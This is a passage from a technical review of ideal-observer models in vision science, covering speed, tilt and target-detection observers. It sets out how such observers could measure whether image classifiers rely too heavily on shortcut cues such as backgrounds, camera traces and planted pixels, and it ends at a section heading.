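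The full observer does this with eight responses and many speeds. At each speed s, the responses follow an approximately normal distribution with covariance matrix C(s). If we treat the means as exactly zero, the log-likelihood is

ln p(R | s) = −½ Rᵀ C(s)⁻¹ R − ½ ln |C(s)| + constant

The first term is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the responses. All speeds were equally common in the movies, so the observer picks the speed with the highest likelihood, interpolating between the speeds in its training set. On 61,000 new movies, its estimates were unbiased over a wide range of speeds.

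Three people, two of them authors of the study, then judged which of two movies was faster. Each made 3,500 judgements and never saw the same movie twice. Their thresholds rose with speed in parallel with the ideal observer's. These participants were 0.50 to 0.64 times as sensitive as the ideal observer, an efficiency of roughly 0.25 to 0.41. Multiplying the ideal observer's d′ by a single constant for each person accounted for more than 95% of the variance in that person's d′ across all speeds.

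When Burge and Geisler replaced the photographs with simple drifting stripes, the ideal observer's thresholds fell by about 30%, because stripes vary less than photographs do. People's thresholds fell by almost the same amount, so the same constants predicted human performance with both kinds of image.

The observer was much less successful at predicting individual answers. On some trials both movies had the same speed, so any preference had to come from the photographs or from noise. After Burge and Geisler added enough noise to lower the observer's performance to a person's level, it predicted people's choices on about 53% of these trials, when guessing would give 50%. But it predicted its own choices on only about 58%, because the noise differed each time, so the same photographs could still have misled both people and the observer.

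Comparing an ideal observer with a network could be more precise than comparing it with people. Chin and Burge (2020) list variation between images, internal noise and suboptimal computation as three limits on performance in natural tasks, and they used an ideal observer for estimating speed to try to separate these limits in people. A standard trained network gives the same output for the same input, so internal noise could not explain why the network fell short of the ideal observer or disagreed with it on particular movies.

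### The tilt observer

Burge and Geisler chose the speeds of their movies, but researchers can measure the true orientation of a surface in the scene itself. In *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes*, Kim and Burge (2018) studied tilt, which is the direction in which a surface leans away from the viewer, while slant is how far it leans. The ground has a tilt of 90°, and the sides of a tree trunk have tilts of 0° and 180°.

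They used 90 stereo photographs of natural scenes with laser measurements of the distance at every pixel, and calculated the true tilt from the distances, which gave them about 600 million examples. They chose three well-known cues instead of learning filters for the task. The cues were how brightness, texture and binocular disparity change across a small region of the image. They divided each cue into 64 levels, which gives 64³, or about 260,000, possible combinations. For each combination, they averaged the true tilts at all the pixels where it occurred.

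The resulting table is the observer. Given a new patch, it measures the three cues and looks up the average in the matching cell, which estimates the mean of the posterior. Unlike the usual formula for weighting cues, this method does not require the cues to be independent or normally distributed.

This simplicity depends on having few cues. With three cues, each cell of the table has about 2,300 examples on average. A fourth cue with 64 levels would reduce this to 36, and a fifth to fewer than one. An observer that used many more features would need far more data or assumptions about the shape of the distributions, like those in the speed observer.

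Three people, again including two authors, saw 3,600 patches of the photographs through small apertures and set a pointer to show the tilt of each. They also judged flat artificial surfaces with the same tilts, slants, distances and contrasts. They were accurate and unbiased on the artificial surfaces but much worse on the natural ones. For example, when the true tilt of a natural patch was 60°, their most common answers were 0° and 90°.

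The ideal observer made the same mistakes as people. Surfaces with tilts near 0° and 90° are far more common in natural scenes than oblique ones, so the observer's estimates move towards those values when the cues are unreliable. With no parameters fitted to the human answers, the observer accounted for 60% to 96% of the variance in five summaries of those answers, such as how the average answer changed with the true tilt.

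The experiment used equal numbers of patches at every tilt, but the observer's table came from scenes in which some tilts were much more common. The observer was therefore ideal for natural scenes but not for the experiment, where an observer with a flat prior should have done better. People's errors resembled those of the observer with the natural prior. A network trained on natural scenes might well make similar errors on a balanced test, and those errors alone would not indicate poor learning.

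People and the ideal observer also tended to make errors on the same patches. Some of this agreement is uninteresting because both are biased toward 0° and 90°, so they will make similar errors on any patch with a tilt of 60°. Kim and Burge removed this effect by subtracting each observer's average error at each true tilt. The remaining errors were significantly correlated, in some cases nearly as strongly as those of two people. Six alternative models predicted people's performance less well.

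This is good evidence that people use these three cues or others that correlate with them, but it can't show which. Likewise, a network whose errors followed the tilt observer's might be measuring a texture gradient or something else that accompanies texture gradients in these scenes.

Another result helps distinguish an observer that uses its prior sensibly from one that ignores the image. Although people were worse at judging oblique surfaces, their answers of 60° were about as trustworthy as their answers of 90°. Kim and Burge explain that people gave oblique answers only when the cues were reliable enough to overcome the prior. A network that always answered "90°" would often be right, but its answers would contain no information about the patch.

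### Detecting targets in natural backgrounds

Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017) extended the study of detection from artificial noise to photographs in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*. They cut 1,204 greyscale photographs into millions of patches and sorted the patches by luminance, contrast and similarity to the target. Similarity measures how closely a patch's mixture of spatial frequencies and orientations matches the target's. They divided each property into ten levels, which gave 1,000 bins.

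The targets were a small patch of stripes and a small plaid. On half of the trials, chosen at random, the computer added a target to a patch from one of the bins. Three people reported whether a target was there. The target amplitude they needed for 69% accuracy rose approximately linearly with each of the three properties.

A simple template predicts these results. It multiplies the image by a copy of the target, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. In any one bin, the backgrounds produce template responses with some standard deviation σ, and a target of amplitude a adds a to the response. The template's d′ is therefore a/σ, and its threshold at a d′ of 1 is simply σ. Sebastian and colleagues measured σ in all the bins and found that one formula accounted for 99.6% of its variance:

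σ = k₀ × (L + k_L) × (C + k_C) × (S + k_S)

L, C and S are the luminance, contrast and similarity, and the k's are fitted constants. With the fitted values, a patch with L = 0.23, C = 0.12 and S = 0.32 has a σ of 0.0083. Doubling the luminance doubles σ, and doubling the contrast multiplies it by 2.15.

People's thresholds had a correlation of 0.98 with the template's. A single efficiency of 0.124 was enough to match the template's thresholds to people's overall, so people needed about 2.8 times as much amplitude as the template in every condition.

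The template performs worse when the type of background changes from trial to trial. Suppose that σ is 0.004 for plain backgrounds and 0.016 for busy ones, and that the targets have amplitudes of 0.008 and 0.032, so that d′ is 2 for both. The best criterion is half the amplitude, which is 0.004 for plain backgrounds and 0.016 for busy ones. The best single criterion for both is about 0.0045, which gives false alarms on 13% of the plain backgrounds and 39% of the busy ones.

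In the corresponding experiment, people were about as accurate with changing backgrounds as with a fixed type. Sebastian and colleagues explain this with a normalised template, which divides the response by an estimate of σ:

Z = template response / [k₀ × (L̂ + k_L) × (Ĉ + k_C) × (Ŝ + k_S)]

The hats mark estimates of the three properties from the target's location and its surroundings. Without a target, Z has a standard deviation of about 1 on any background, so a single criterion works everywhere. A criterion of 1.65, for instance, gives false alarms on 5% of trials.

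Neither template is strictly an ideal observer. The plain template is ideal for a known target in white noise, but the researchers say it isn't optimal for natural backgrounds. An efficiency measured against the plain template may therefore be too high, and a network could outperform it without using a shortcut.

Matching the template observer's pattern of thresholds would also be weak evidence that a network uses the whole target. When Sebastian and colleagues removed some of the template's pixels, all the observer's thresholds rose by about the same factor, so luminance, contrast and similarity still affected them in much the same way.

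Later work added other factors. In *Local reliability weighting explains identification of partially masked objects in natural images*, Sebastian, Seemiller and Geisler (2020) studied targets that the background hides more in some places than in others. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* attributes another effect of the background to people's uncertainty about a target's exact position.

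Sorting the backgrounds may be the most useful part of this work for detecting shortcuts. The computer adds targets at random, so the background can't predict whether a target is present. A network that has learned from ordinary photographs that targets usually appear against grass should therefore give more false alarms on grass than on other backgrounds. A plain template would do the same if grass had a larger σ. Comparing grass with other backgrounds that have the same σ would separate the two explanations.

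### What measured scenes add to the test

For the pneumonia scans, a classifier could get the expected answer by recognising the hospital, and the labels did not show this. In the tilt task, the correct answer is a physical property of the scene that a laser measured separately from the photograph. "Scene structure" therefore has a definite meaning in this task, which it lacks when the task is to name an object.

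Researchers can also use the measurements to build restricted observers with little extra work. One observer could use a table built from texture alone, another a table built from disparity alone, and a third only how common each tilt is. Kim and Burge report that averaging the estimates from the three separate cues does worse than using the full table. Researchers could compare a network with each of these observers, patch by patch.

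Datasets with measured ground truth can still contain regularities that a network could use as shortcuts. For example, the ground is usually at the bottom of a photograph, so a network that receives the whole picture could get many tilts right from position alone. The tilt observer doesn't use position, but a researcher could build another that does and test which observer's estimates the network's match more closely. Researchers can't run this test with the dead leaves observer, because nothing in its images has a measured depth or orientation.

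Comparisons of trained networks with observers of this kind are hard to find. There may be none from 2024 to 2026 for speed, depth, disparity or tilt. The evidence so far shows that these observers predict people's performance well, including some of their individual errors. The idea that they would be equally informative about networks is an inference.

### The limits of an estimated ideal

The speed observer is ideal given those eight filters and normally distributed responses. The filters discard information, so an ideal observer that used the whole movie would do at least as well. A network that beat the speed observer might just have better filters. Burge's *A new image-computable approach to sensory-perceptual estimation and discrimination* describes a newer type, the spectral ideal observer, which works directly on an image's frequency components and doesn't assume that targets have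 a standard spatial structure.

The model of the eye also makes a substantial difference, because it removes fine detail and rapid changes. A network usually receives camera images, so comparing it with the observer would require new filters learned from those images.

Burge and Jaini warn that the filters can be no better than the training set. The movies in the speed study, for example, contained no occlusions. Burge and Geisler found only modest changes when they replaced the photographs with noise that had a natural spectrum. Training the observer on drifting stripes and testing it on natural movies made a larger difference.

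The tilt observer similarly depends on the camera's position and direction. The camera was at eye height and pointed straight ahead, and Kim and Burge note that surface orientations have different statistics at different elevations. The observer's prior could be badly wrong for drone images of rooftops taken from above. A network trained on such images might then disagree with the observer because the network was right.

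### Height in the image as a cue to depth

In depth estimation, a cue can be a real regularity of scenes and still cause failures. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested four published networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. All four used an obstacle's vertical position in the image to estimate its distance and did not use its apparent size.

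Vertical position is informative because most objects stand on the ground, and more distant parts of the ground appear closer to the horizon. On flat ground, the distance to an object is

Z = f × h / v

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h is its height above the ground, and v is how many pixels below the horizon the object touches the ground. If f is 720 pixels and h is 1.65 metres, an object 20 metres away touches the ground about 59 pixels below the horizon, and one 40 metres away about 30 pixels below it. The rule even works for unfamiliar objects, and van Dijk and de Croon found that the networks could judge the distance of kinds of obstacle that weren't in their training set.

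The rule fails when the camera's angle changes and the network doesn't correct for it. If the camera in this example tips down by 1°, everything in the image moves up by about 13 pixels. An observer that assumes the horizon is in its usual place will estimate that the object 20 metres away is at 25 metres and the one 40 metres away is at 69 metres. The four networks only partly detected changes in the camera's angle, and small changes disturbed their estimates. Their rule is therefore a shortcut by the definition used here, although it is based on the geometry of the scene.

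An ideal observer could help to show whether the networks relied too much on vertical position. Suppose that bumps and braking vary the camera's angle with a standard deviation of 0.3°, and that the observer can't detect these changes. If it estimates distance from vertical position, its error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 metres at a distance of 20 metres and 5.1 metres at 40 metres. If cars vary in size by about 10%, the corresponding errors from using apparent size are 2 and 4 metres. The usual formula for combining independent cues then gives vertical position an ideal weight of 71% at 20 metres and 38% at 40 metres. A network that ignored size would therefore rely too much on vertical position at both distances, especially for the more distant cars.

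However, if the camera were perfectly steady and the road flat, the ideal observer would also rely almost entirely on vertical position. The networks' behaviour might then be close to optimal for their training data, and tipping the camera would show only that the new images differed from the training images. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much the camera's angle varied in the training footage.

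They would also have to check whether the horizon was visible. Some experiments reverse a cue without leaving any sign in the image, but tipping the camera often leaves evidence, because the horizon moves with the objects. An ideal observer with enough varied footage would learn to measure height from the visible horizon, so its estimates would hardly change when the camera tipped. If a network had the same footage and still made large errors, it would be failing to use available information about the scene.

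## Experiments that plant, remove or reverse a cue

Tipping the camera showed that depth networks relied on vertical position, but not whether they relied on it too much. Most evidence of shortcuts in vision models comes from experiments like this, in which researchers add a cue to the training images, or remove or reverse it at test, and see whether the model's answers change. Few researchers calculate how much the answers should have changed, though an ideal observer could provide that estimate.

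### Predictive features and available features

Hermann and colleagues ran the closest existing test of the whole idea by comparing networks with an optimal classifier. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Only predictivity should matter to an ideal observer.

Each example begins as two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. In one category their means are μ_c and μ_s, and in the other −μ_c and −μ_s. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and within a category their correlation σ is 0.6. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. The program then multiplies each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor, and adds the two resulting vectors. Amplifying the shortcut makes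 it larger in the network's input but adds no information.

The optimal classifier for these data is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights proportional to

shortcut: μ_s − σμ_c

core: μ_c − σμ_s

If the core feature's predictivity is 90% and the shortcut's is 85%, the shortcut's ideal weight is about 40% of the core feature's (0.27 versus 0.66). If the shortcut's predictivity were 78%, its ideal weight would be zero. It would still predict the label correctly 78% of the time on its own, but it would add no information to the core feature.

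Hermann and colleagues measured reliance by comparing answers with a shortcut-only rule and a core-only rule. Their formula is equivalent to this one whenever the answers match each rule at least half of the time:

reliance = 2 × (share matching the shortcut rule − share matching the core rule)

shortcut bias = network's reliance − optimal classifier's reliance

A reliance of −1 means that the answers follow the core feature alone, and +1 means that they follow the shortcut alone. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, the formulas give:

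| Decision rule | Matches shortcut rule | Matches core rule | Reliance | Shortcut bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 50% | 100% | −1 | −0.33 | 90.0% |
| Optimal | 58% | 92% | −0.67 | 0 | 90.7% |
| Matches both equally often | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.67 | 90.0% |

Comparison with the optimal classifier shows that a network that matched both rules equally often relies on the shortcut far more than the data justify. The network's accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because it is within a percentage point of the optimum and the same as that of a network that ignores the shortcut completely.

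When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was 0.53 in one trained network. The optimal classifier gives the same answers with or without amplification, so the extra reliance has no basis in the data.

Hermann and colleagues also derive how sensitive a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear unit, is to each feature. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as strong in the input as the core feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both, whatever the amplification.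 The derivation relies on several approximations, including very little variation within each category, so the exact threshold may not hold for real networks.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adapts the two measures to realistic datasets. It measures availability by how well a set of labels lines up with the patterns a network learns fastest. This could help predict which cue a network will learn, but it doesn't provide the optimal classifier that Hermann and colleagues had for their synthetic data.

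### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 pictures to classify the type of bird. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did.

As the background became more predictive, the network did better on pictures where the bird and background matched and much worse where they conflicted. The optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less. The same pattern appeared in photographs of celebrities, where the network had to predict the label "attractive" and smiling was the other cue.

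The optimal classifier should be this stable because a bird cue that is right 99% of the time favours its label by 99 to 1, while a background that is right 95% of the time favours its label by only 19 to 1. If the two cues' errors are independent, an ideal observer should follow the bird in every conflict until the background is more than 99% predictive.

However, this assumes an observer that can recognise the bird reliably, which a network trained on 1,200 pictures may not be able to do. If it identified the type of bird correctly from the animal alone only 80% of the time, the animal would give it evidence of 4 to 1, and following the background would be correct. The result shows that the network relied on the background more than a good recogniser of birds would, but not whether the cause was a bad choice of weights or poor recognition of birds.

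Enlarging the bird, or removing patches of the background, turning it grey, blurring it or adding noise to it, made the network more likely to follow the bird when the cues conflicted. The researchers conclude that availability matters as well as predictivity. This is probably right, but some of these changes also destroy information. An ideal observer would rely less on a background that was mostly missing, so the optimal curve needs recalculating after each change.

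The same difficulty arises with Fourier filtering, which removes some of an image's spatial frequencies. Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio studied networks' sensitivity to filtered images in 2017, and Hermann and colleagues cite their work among experiments that change the frequencies in training images. The images in a dataset can share regularities in their spectrum, so a network that fails on filtered images people still recognise may have learned a rule that depends on the spectrum. But a filter can also remove detail that an ideal observer would use. A fair benchmark would limit the ideal observer to the frequencies that the filter leaves in place.

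### Features that networks use and people miss

People sometimes fail to use a clearly visible predictive cue. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and convolutional networks to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories. Each object consisted of coloured patches arranged in segments. Its overall shape predicted its category, as did a second feature that differed between experiments: the location of one patch, the colour of one segment, the size of the patches or the colour of the whole object.

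They used four kinds of test image:

| Test image | Relies on shape | Relies on the other feature | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features present, as in training | High | High | High |
| Features from different categories | High | Low | Medium |
| Shape only | High | Low | High |
| Other feature only | Low | High | High |

The entries show how well each kind of observer should score. A correct answer is the category that the shape indicates, except in the last row, where there is no coherent shape.

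Malhotra and colleagues also ran an "ideal inference model", a Bayesian observer that started with no preference between features and updated its beliefs after each training image. When both features were perfectly predictive, it learned both. On images with conflicting features, it usually assigned about 50% probability to the category the shape indicated.

The exception was the patch-location experiment, where the model mostly followed the patch. A patch at one category's location also means plain background at the locations that matter for the other categories, and these blank spots are evidence too. Without an ideal observer, a network that followed the patch here might seem biased against shape, when in fact the patch provided stronger evidence.

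People relied on shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when 20% of the training images had no diagnostic shape and the other feature was therefore more predictive. When the other feature was the colour of the whole object, some people used colour and others used shape, but they generally didn't learn both. The networks tended to use the non-shape features, and used them more as they became more predictive. Pretraining a network to favour shape didn't prevent this, even when the researchers then froze its convolutional layers.

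Closeness to the ideal observer is a poor measure of good vision here. People ignored information that the ideal observer used, but their rule, unlike the ideal observer's, would probably still work if a patch changed colour. One explanation is that people have a strong prior, from a lifetime of experience, that shape identifies objects. An ideal observer with that prior would also be slow to rely on a coloured patch. But the prior can't be the whole explanation, because people still failed to learn the task when the objects had no diagnostic shape, or when the researchers told them what type of feature to look for. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that some features are too demanding for people to learn from.

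### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people. A digital photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and of later processing, such as JPEG compression, which makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the image or find similar ones.

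Linear classifiers were trained to identify how a picture had been processed from the output of each encoder, which was kept fixed. For the best encoders, they identified the level of compression, sharpening or resizing in ImageNet pictures more than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for the six levels of compression and 33% for the three levels of sharpening or resizing. Traces of the processing were strongest in encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching pictures with captions.

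To test for traces of the camera itself, Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each picture, leaving too little of the scene for the encoders to recognise objects. Photographers use different cameras for different subjects, so without the mask the classifier might have inferred the type of lens from seeing a bird, for example. With the mask, it still identified the manufacturer from nine possibilities more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and over 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

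Information in an encoder's output doesn't necessarily affect tasks that use that output. To measure the effect, the researchers classified each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar encodings. In one arrangement, they gave the test picture the same compression as the training pictures of its own category, and gave the other training pictures a different compression. In the other arrangement, the test picture shared its compression with the training pictures of the wrong categories instead. The objects were identical in both arrangements, so any difference in accuracy came from the compression.

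*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a similar one for camera type. In the camera test, the network has to find another picture of the same object, taken with a different kind of camera, among distractors from either kind.

| ResNet-50 version | Difference due to JPEG | Due to resizing | Due to camera type | Ordinary accuracy |
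|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Extra image changes in training | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Correction after training | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both remedies | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The extra changes were blurring, altering the colours and converting some pictures to grey. The correction added a layer that made the compression harder to identify. The compression traces interfere with a few percent of this network's classifications in a setup designed to bring out their effect, but the network mostly relies on something else.

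The network trained with extra image changes lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. This fits the idea that camera traces act as a shortcut, but it is weak evidence on its own because blurring and changing colours also make a network less dependent on texture and colour.

Stojnić and colleagues gathered stronger evidence by planting the link between JPEG settings and image categories. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A fraction p of the training pictures got their category's setting, and the others got a random one. As p rose, the networks became more sensitive to compression and less accurate on the original test pictures. They became more accurate on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set, so the shortcut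 would have raised scores on an ordinary i.i.d. test.

A planted link also makes it possible to calculate how much reliance on it is justified. A picture's JPEG setting should favour a category assigned to that setting over one assigned to another by a factor of

1 + 22p / (1 − p)

This factor is 3.4 when p is 10%, 23 when p is 50% and 89 when p is 80%. An ideal observer that could identify the setting with certainty would multiply its odds by it. JPEG alone would be nearly useless even at p = 100%, because about 45 categories share each setting and an observer that ignored the picture's content would be right only 2.2% of the time. It would mainly help to separate categories that look alike.

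Stojnić and colleagues did not compare their networks with such an observer, but they could do so by changing a picture's compression and checking whether the network's odds shift by more than this factor. Planting the JPEG link also made networks more sensitive to resizing and camera type, although the researchers had not linked either to the categories. This suggests excess reliance, because the ideal observer has no reason to change in this way. The networks seem to have learned to use faint pixel-level traces in general.

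Natural links between cameras and subjects are harder to judge. Stojnić and colleagues found that, in a collection of 40 million captioned web pictures, those of football tend to have longer focal lengths than those of plots of land. They trained encoders on three subsets of 6.4 million pictures, in which the link between subject and camera settings was stronger than, the same as or weaker than in the full collection. The encoders trained on the subset with the strongest link were the most easily misled by camera type. But long lenses are common at football matches because the players are far away, so the link may hold in other collections. As with cows and grass, whether an observer should use the link depends on where the next pictures will come from.

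### Which layers learn the shortcut

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) describes an experiment that helps determine whether a network fails because it gives the shortcut too much weight or because it extracts too little information from the object.

Tsoy and Konstantinov blended handwritten digits into the corners of small photographs in ten categories. The digits were random in the clean training set, but nearly every digit matched the picture's category in the skewed set. A ResNet-18 trained on the skewed set misclassified 25.3% of clean test pictures, compared with 4.3% for one trained on the clean set. To find the source of the extra errors, they divided the network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on skewed pictures and the rest on clean ones.

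Keeping the first five blocks of the skewed network and retraining only the last layer on clean pictures removes about 76% of the extra errors. The skewed network's features therefore still contained most of the information about the objects, but its last layer weighted those features badly for clean pictures. The remaining 24% reflects information that the earlier blocks had lost or made harder to use. Across three datasets and four kinds of network, retraining the last layer removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors.

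In the opposite combination, where the first five blocks learn from clean pictures and only the last layer learns from skewed ones, the network makes almost no extra errors. The clean blocks have learned to ignore the digits, so the last layer has little information about them to use. The earlier blocks must encode the shortcut before the last layer can use it. In the ResNet-18, the third and fourth blocks contributed most to this encoding, but no single block accounted for the whole effect. The pattern varied with the dataset and the type of network.

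These figures come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they began with good features for recognising objects. A network trained on images with the digits from the start might lose more information about the objects.

An ideal observer would make some of the extra errors too. In the skewed set, 127 of every 128 pictures had a matching digit and the rest had a random one. A clear digit favours its category over any other by about 1,270 to 1, so the ideal observer should follow it unless the picture provides stronger evidence. In a milder version, where 15 of every 16 digits matched, the factor is about 150, and the ResNet-18's error rate was only 11.5%. The ideal observer's error rate would also be lower in this version, but nobody has calculated how much of the ResNet-18's increase in errors it would share.

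*Invisible Shortcuts* found that the ability to identify JPEG settings, a type of camera trace, rose over the first three of five blocks in an ordinary ResNet-50 and then fell, as if the later blocks discarded the information. In a network trained with a strong planted link, this ability kept rising.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in robots that follow spoken or written commands using a camera. During training, each of two tasks always came with its own camera viewpoint. At test, the researchers paired the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

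Models trained on the same data behaved very differently. Some often followed the viewpoint, while SmolVLA, a fairly small model, never did. In early layers, visual information pushed the models towards the wrong task, and in some models later layers used the instruction to correct this. An ideal observer could not have predicted which models would follow the viewpoint, because the instruction and the viewpoint were perfectly linked in the training data. A rule based on either one was optimal there, and only the crossed test could distinguish the two rules.

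### A shortcut one pixel wide

The clearest demonstration that an ideal observer can use a shortcut changes only one pixel per picture. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. For each category, they chose a position and an extreme colour, such as pure red, and set the pixel there to that colour in every training picture of the category. They wanted to protect photographs from people who might train networks on them without permission.

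A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures classified 99.97% of them correctly, but only 15.5% of them once the planted pixels were removed, when guessing would give 10%. Wu and colleagues also moved the planted pixels to pictures from other categories, and the network chose the category the pixel came from 72% of the time. A network trained on the original pictures classified 99.5% of the pictures with planted pixels correctly, and it chose the moved pixel's category no more often than chance.

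(There were only eight colours for ten categories, so at least two categories must have shared a colour. The network probably distinguished them partly by the pixel's position. This qualifies the claim that a convolutional network can't use location, since such networks can pick up some information about position from the edges of the image.)

The optimal classifier for the planted distribution can simply check ten positions and find the one with the planted colour. It can go wrong only if another category's colour happens to appear at that category's position, and then the rest of the picture can break the tie. A ResNet-18 trained on the original pictures classifies about 94% of new ones correctly, and a single planted pixel should make little difference to it. The simple classifier would therefore outperform the ResNet-18 on new planted pictures, even though it ignores the animals.

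The ideal observer's posterior is undefined for a clean picture. Every picture in the planted distribution contains its category's pixel, so a picture without one has zero probability under all ten categories, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The network's failure on clean pictures shows that it relied on the pixel, but not that it relied on it more than its training data justified, because the pixel was never missing from that data.

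If 1% of the training pictures had no planted pixel, the ideal observer should use the rest of the picture to classify the animal whenever the pixel is missing. If it knows what the animals look like, it should be right at least as often as a network trained on clean pictures. A network that still scored 15% would be far below the ideal.

Reversing the cue gives a different result. Imagine a picture of a cat with the dog pixel, and suppose that an unplanted picture has this colour in this position once in 1,000 times. The pixel then favours a dog by

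0.99 / (0.01 × 0.001) = 99,000 to 1

The ideal observer would call the picture a dog unless the rest of the image favoured a cat more strongly than the pixel favoured a dog. Removing the pixel is therefore a better test of excessive reliance, though reversing it is a more sensitive test of whether the network uses the pixel at all.

A researcher must suspect a cue before changing it, but does not need to know the distribution of images. Wu and colleagues could show that their network relied on the pixel without modelling what cats look like. To calculate how much reliance is justified, a researcher needs to know the probabilities that link the cue to the label and the strength of the other evidence in the picture. Planting the cue gives the probabilities exactly, which is why the JPEG factors above take one line to calculate. For photographs, the strength of the other evidence is still unknown.

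Researchers can sometimes look for a cue without naming it in advance. The Bubbles method hides most of an image, leaving randomly placed patches visible, and finds which patches lead to correct answers. *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* used this method to find which parts of objects people relied on, and also examined the strategies of a pixel-level ideal observer and the network AlexNet on the same images. Each person used only a few parts of each object, and these parts mostly differed from person to person. If a network relied heavily on a region that was nearly useless to the ideal observer, that would suggest its reliance was misplaced. This comparison would miss a planted pixel, because the ideal observer would use it too.

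## How ideal observers are approximated when they cannot be derived

To calculate how far a network should rely on a cue, a researcher needs to know how strong the other evidence in the picture is. For photographs, nobody can derive this exactly. An ideal observer needs the probability of the whole image under each hypothesis, which is a sum over everything else that might vary in the scene. For an image s and the hypothesis that it shows a cow,

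p(s | cow) = Σ p(s | scene) × p(scene | cow)

where the sum runs over every possible scene with a cow in it. These scenes differ in breed, posture, distance, lighting and background, none of which matters to the question. The dead leaves observer has a formula for every term, and the number of partitions still limits it to about ten pixels. A photograph can have millions of pixels, and it comes without formulas.

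Much of the work on approximating ideal observers comes from medical imaging, where engineers use them to measure how much useful information a scanner captures. The observer's task is usually to decide whether a scan contains a tumour.

### Sampling the possible backgrounds

Suppose a scan g consists of background tissue b, random noise and perhaps a tumour, which adds a known pattern s to the image. If the observer had the exact background, this would be the familiar task of detecting a known pattern in noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at each pixel, the likelihood ratio would be

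Λ(g | b) = exp[Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − bᵢ)/σ² − Σ sᵢ²/(2σ²)]

Every patient's tissue is different, so the observer has to average over possible backgrounds. Drawing them at random doesn't work because almost none are close enough to the background in the scan. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, simulated 64 × 64-pixel scans with an average of five soft-edged lumps in random places. With their settings, moving one lump by a single pixel typically makes the scan about 20 times less likely. For a scan with five lumps, only about one random background in 200 trillion would have exactly five lumps, all within a pixel of the right places.

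Markov-chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) finds plausible backgrounds by making small changes to a current guess:

1. Start with any background.
2. Propose a small random change, such as moving one lump.
3. Compare how probable the old and new backgrounds are, given the scan and assuming that there is no tumour. Accept the change if the new one is more probable. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
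4. Repeat many thousands of times, and average Λ(g | b) over the backgrounds visited.

With enough steps, this average converges to the likelihood ratio that the ideal observer uses. The method takes a lot of computation because each image requires its own chain. Zhou and colleagues used 200,000 backgrounds per chain when the tumour was fixed and 400,000 when its position and shape varied. For their 400 test images, the totals were 80 million backgrounds in the first case and 160 million in the second.

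A chain can also get stuck among similar backgrounds and miss better ones, so researchers have to design suitable changes for each type of image. As of 2019, Zhou and colleagues knew of applications only to fairly simple models, such as lumpy backgrounds and simplified torsos. *Markov-Chain Monte Carlo Approximation of the Ideal Observer using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) and a follow-up, *Ideal Observer Computation by Use of Markov-Chain Monte Carlo* (2023), combine sampling with networks that learn to generate realistic backgrounds. The generator limits how good the result can be, because the chain can visit only backgrounds that the generator can produce. Other samplers use a database of anatomy, but *Ideal-observer computation with anthropomorphic phantoms using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Rahman, Yu and Jha, 2022) points out that researchers should measure performance over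 a realistic distribution of patients.

The averaging formula assumes that the target is equally likely on every background, which isn't true of cows and grass. To allow for such a link, one multiplies each Λ(g | b) by

p(b | target) / p(b | no target)

If grass appears in 90% of cow pictures and 20% of other pictures, this factor is 4.5 for a grassy background and 0.125 for one without grass. An observer that includes the factor is ideal for the dataset, while one that omits it ignores the link between background and label but still uses everything else. The same chain could therefore provide both a full observer and one without the shortcut. But this requires a model of photographs to sample from, and the formula would need to change because a cow hides the grass behind it instead of adding light to it.

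### Networks trained on labelled images

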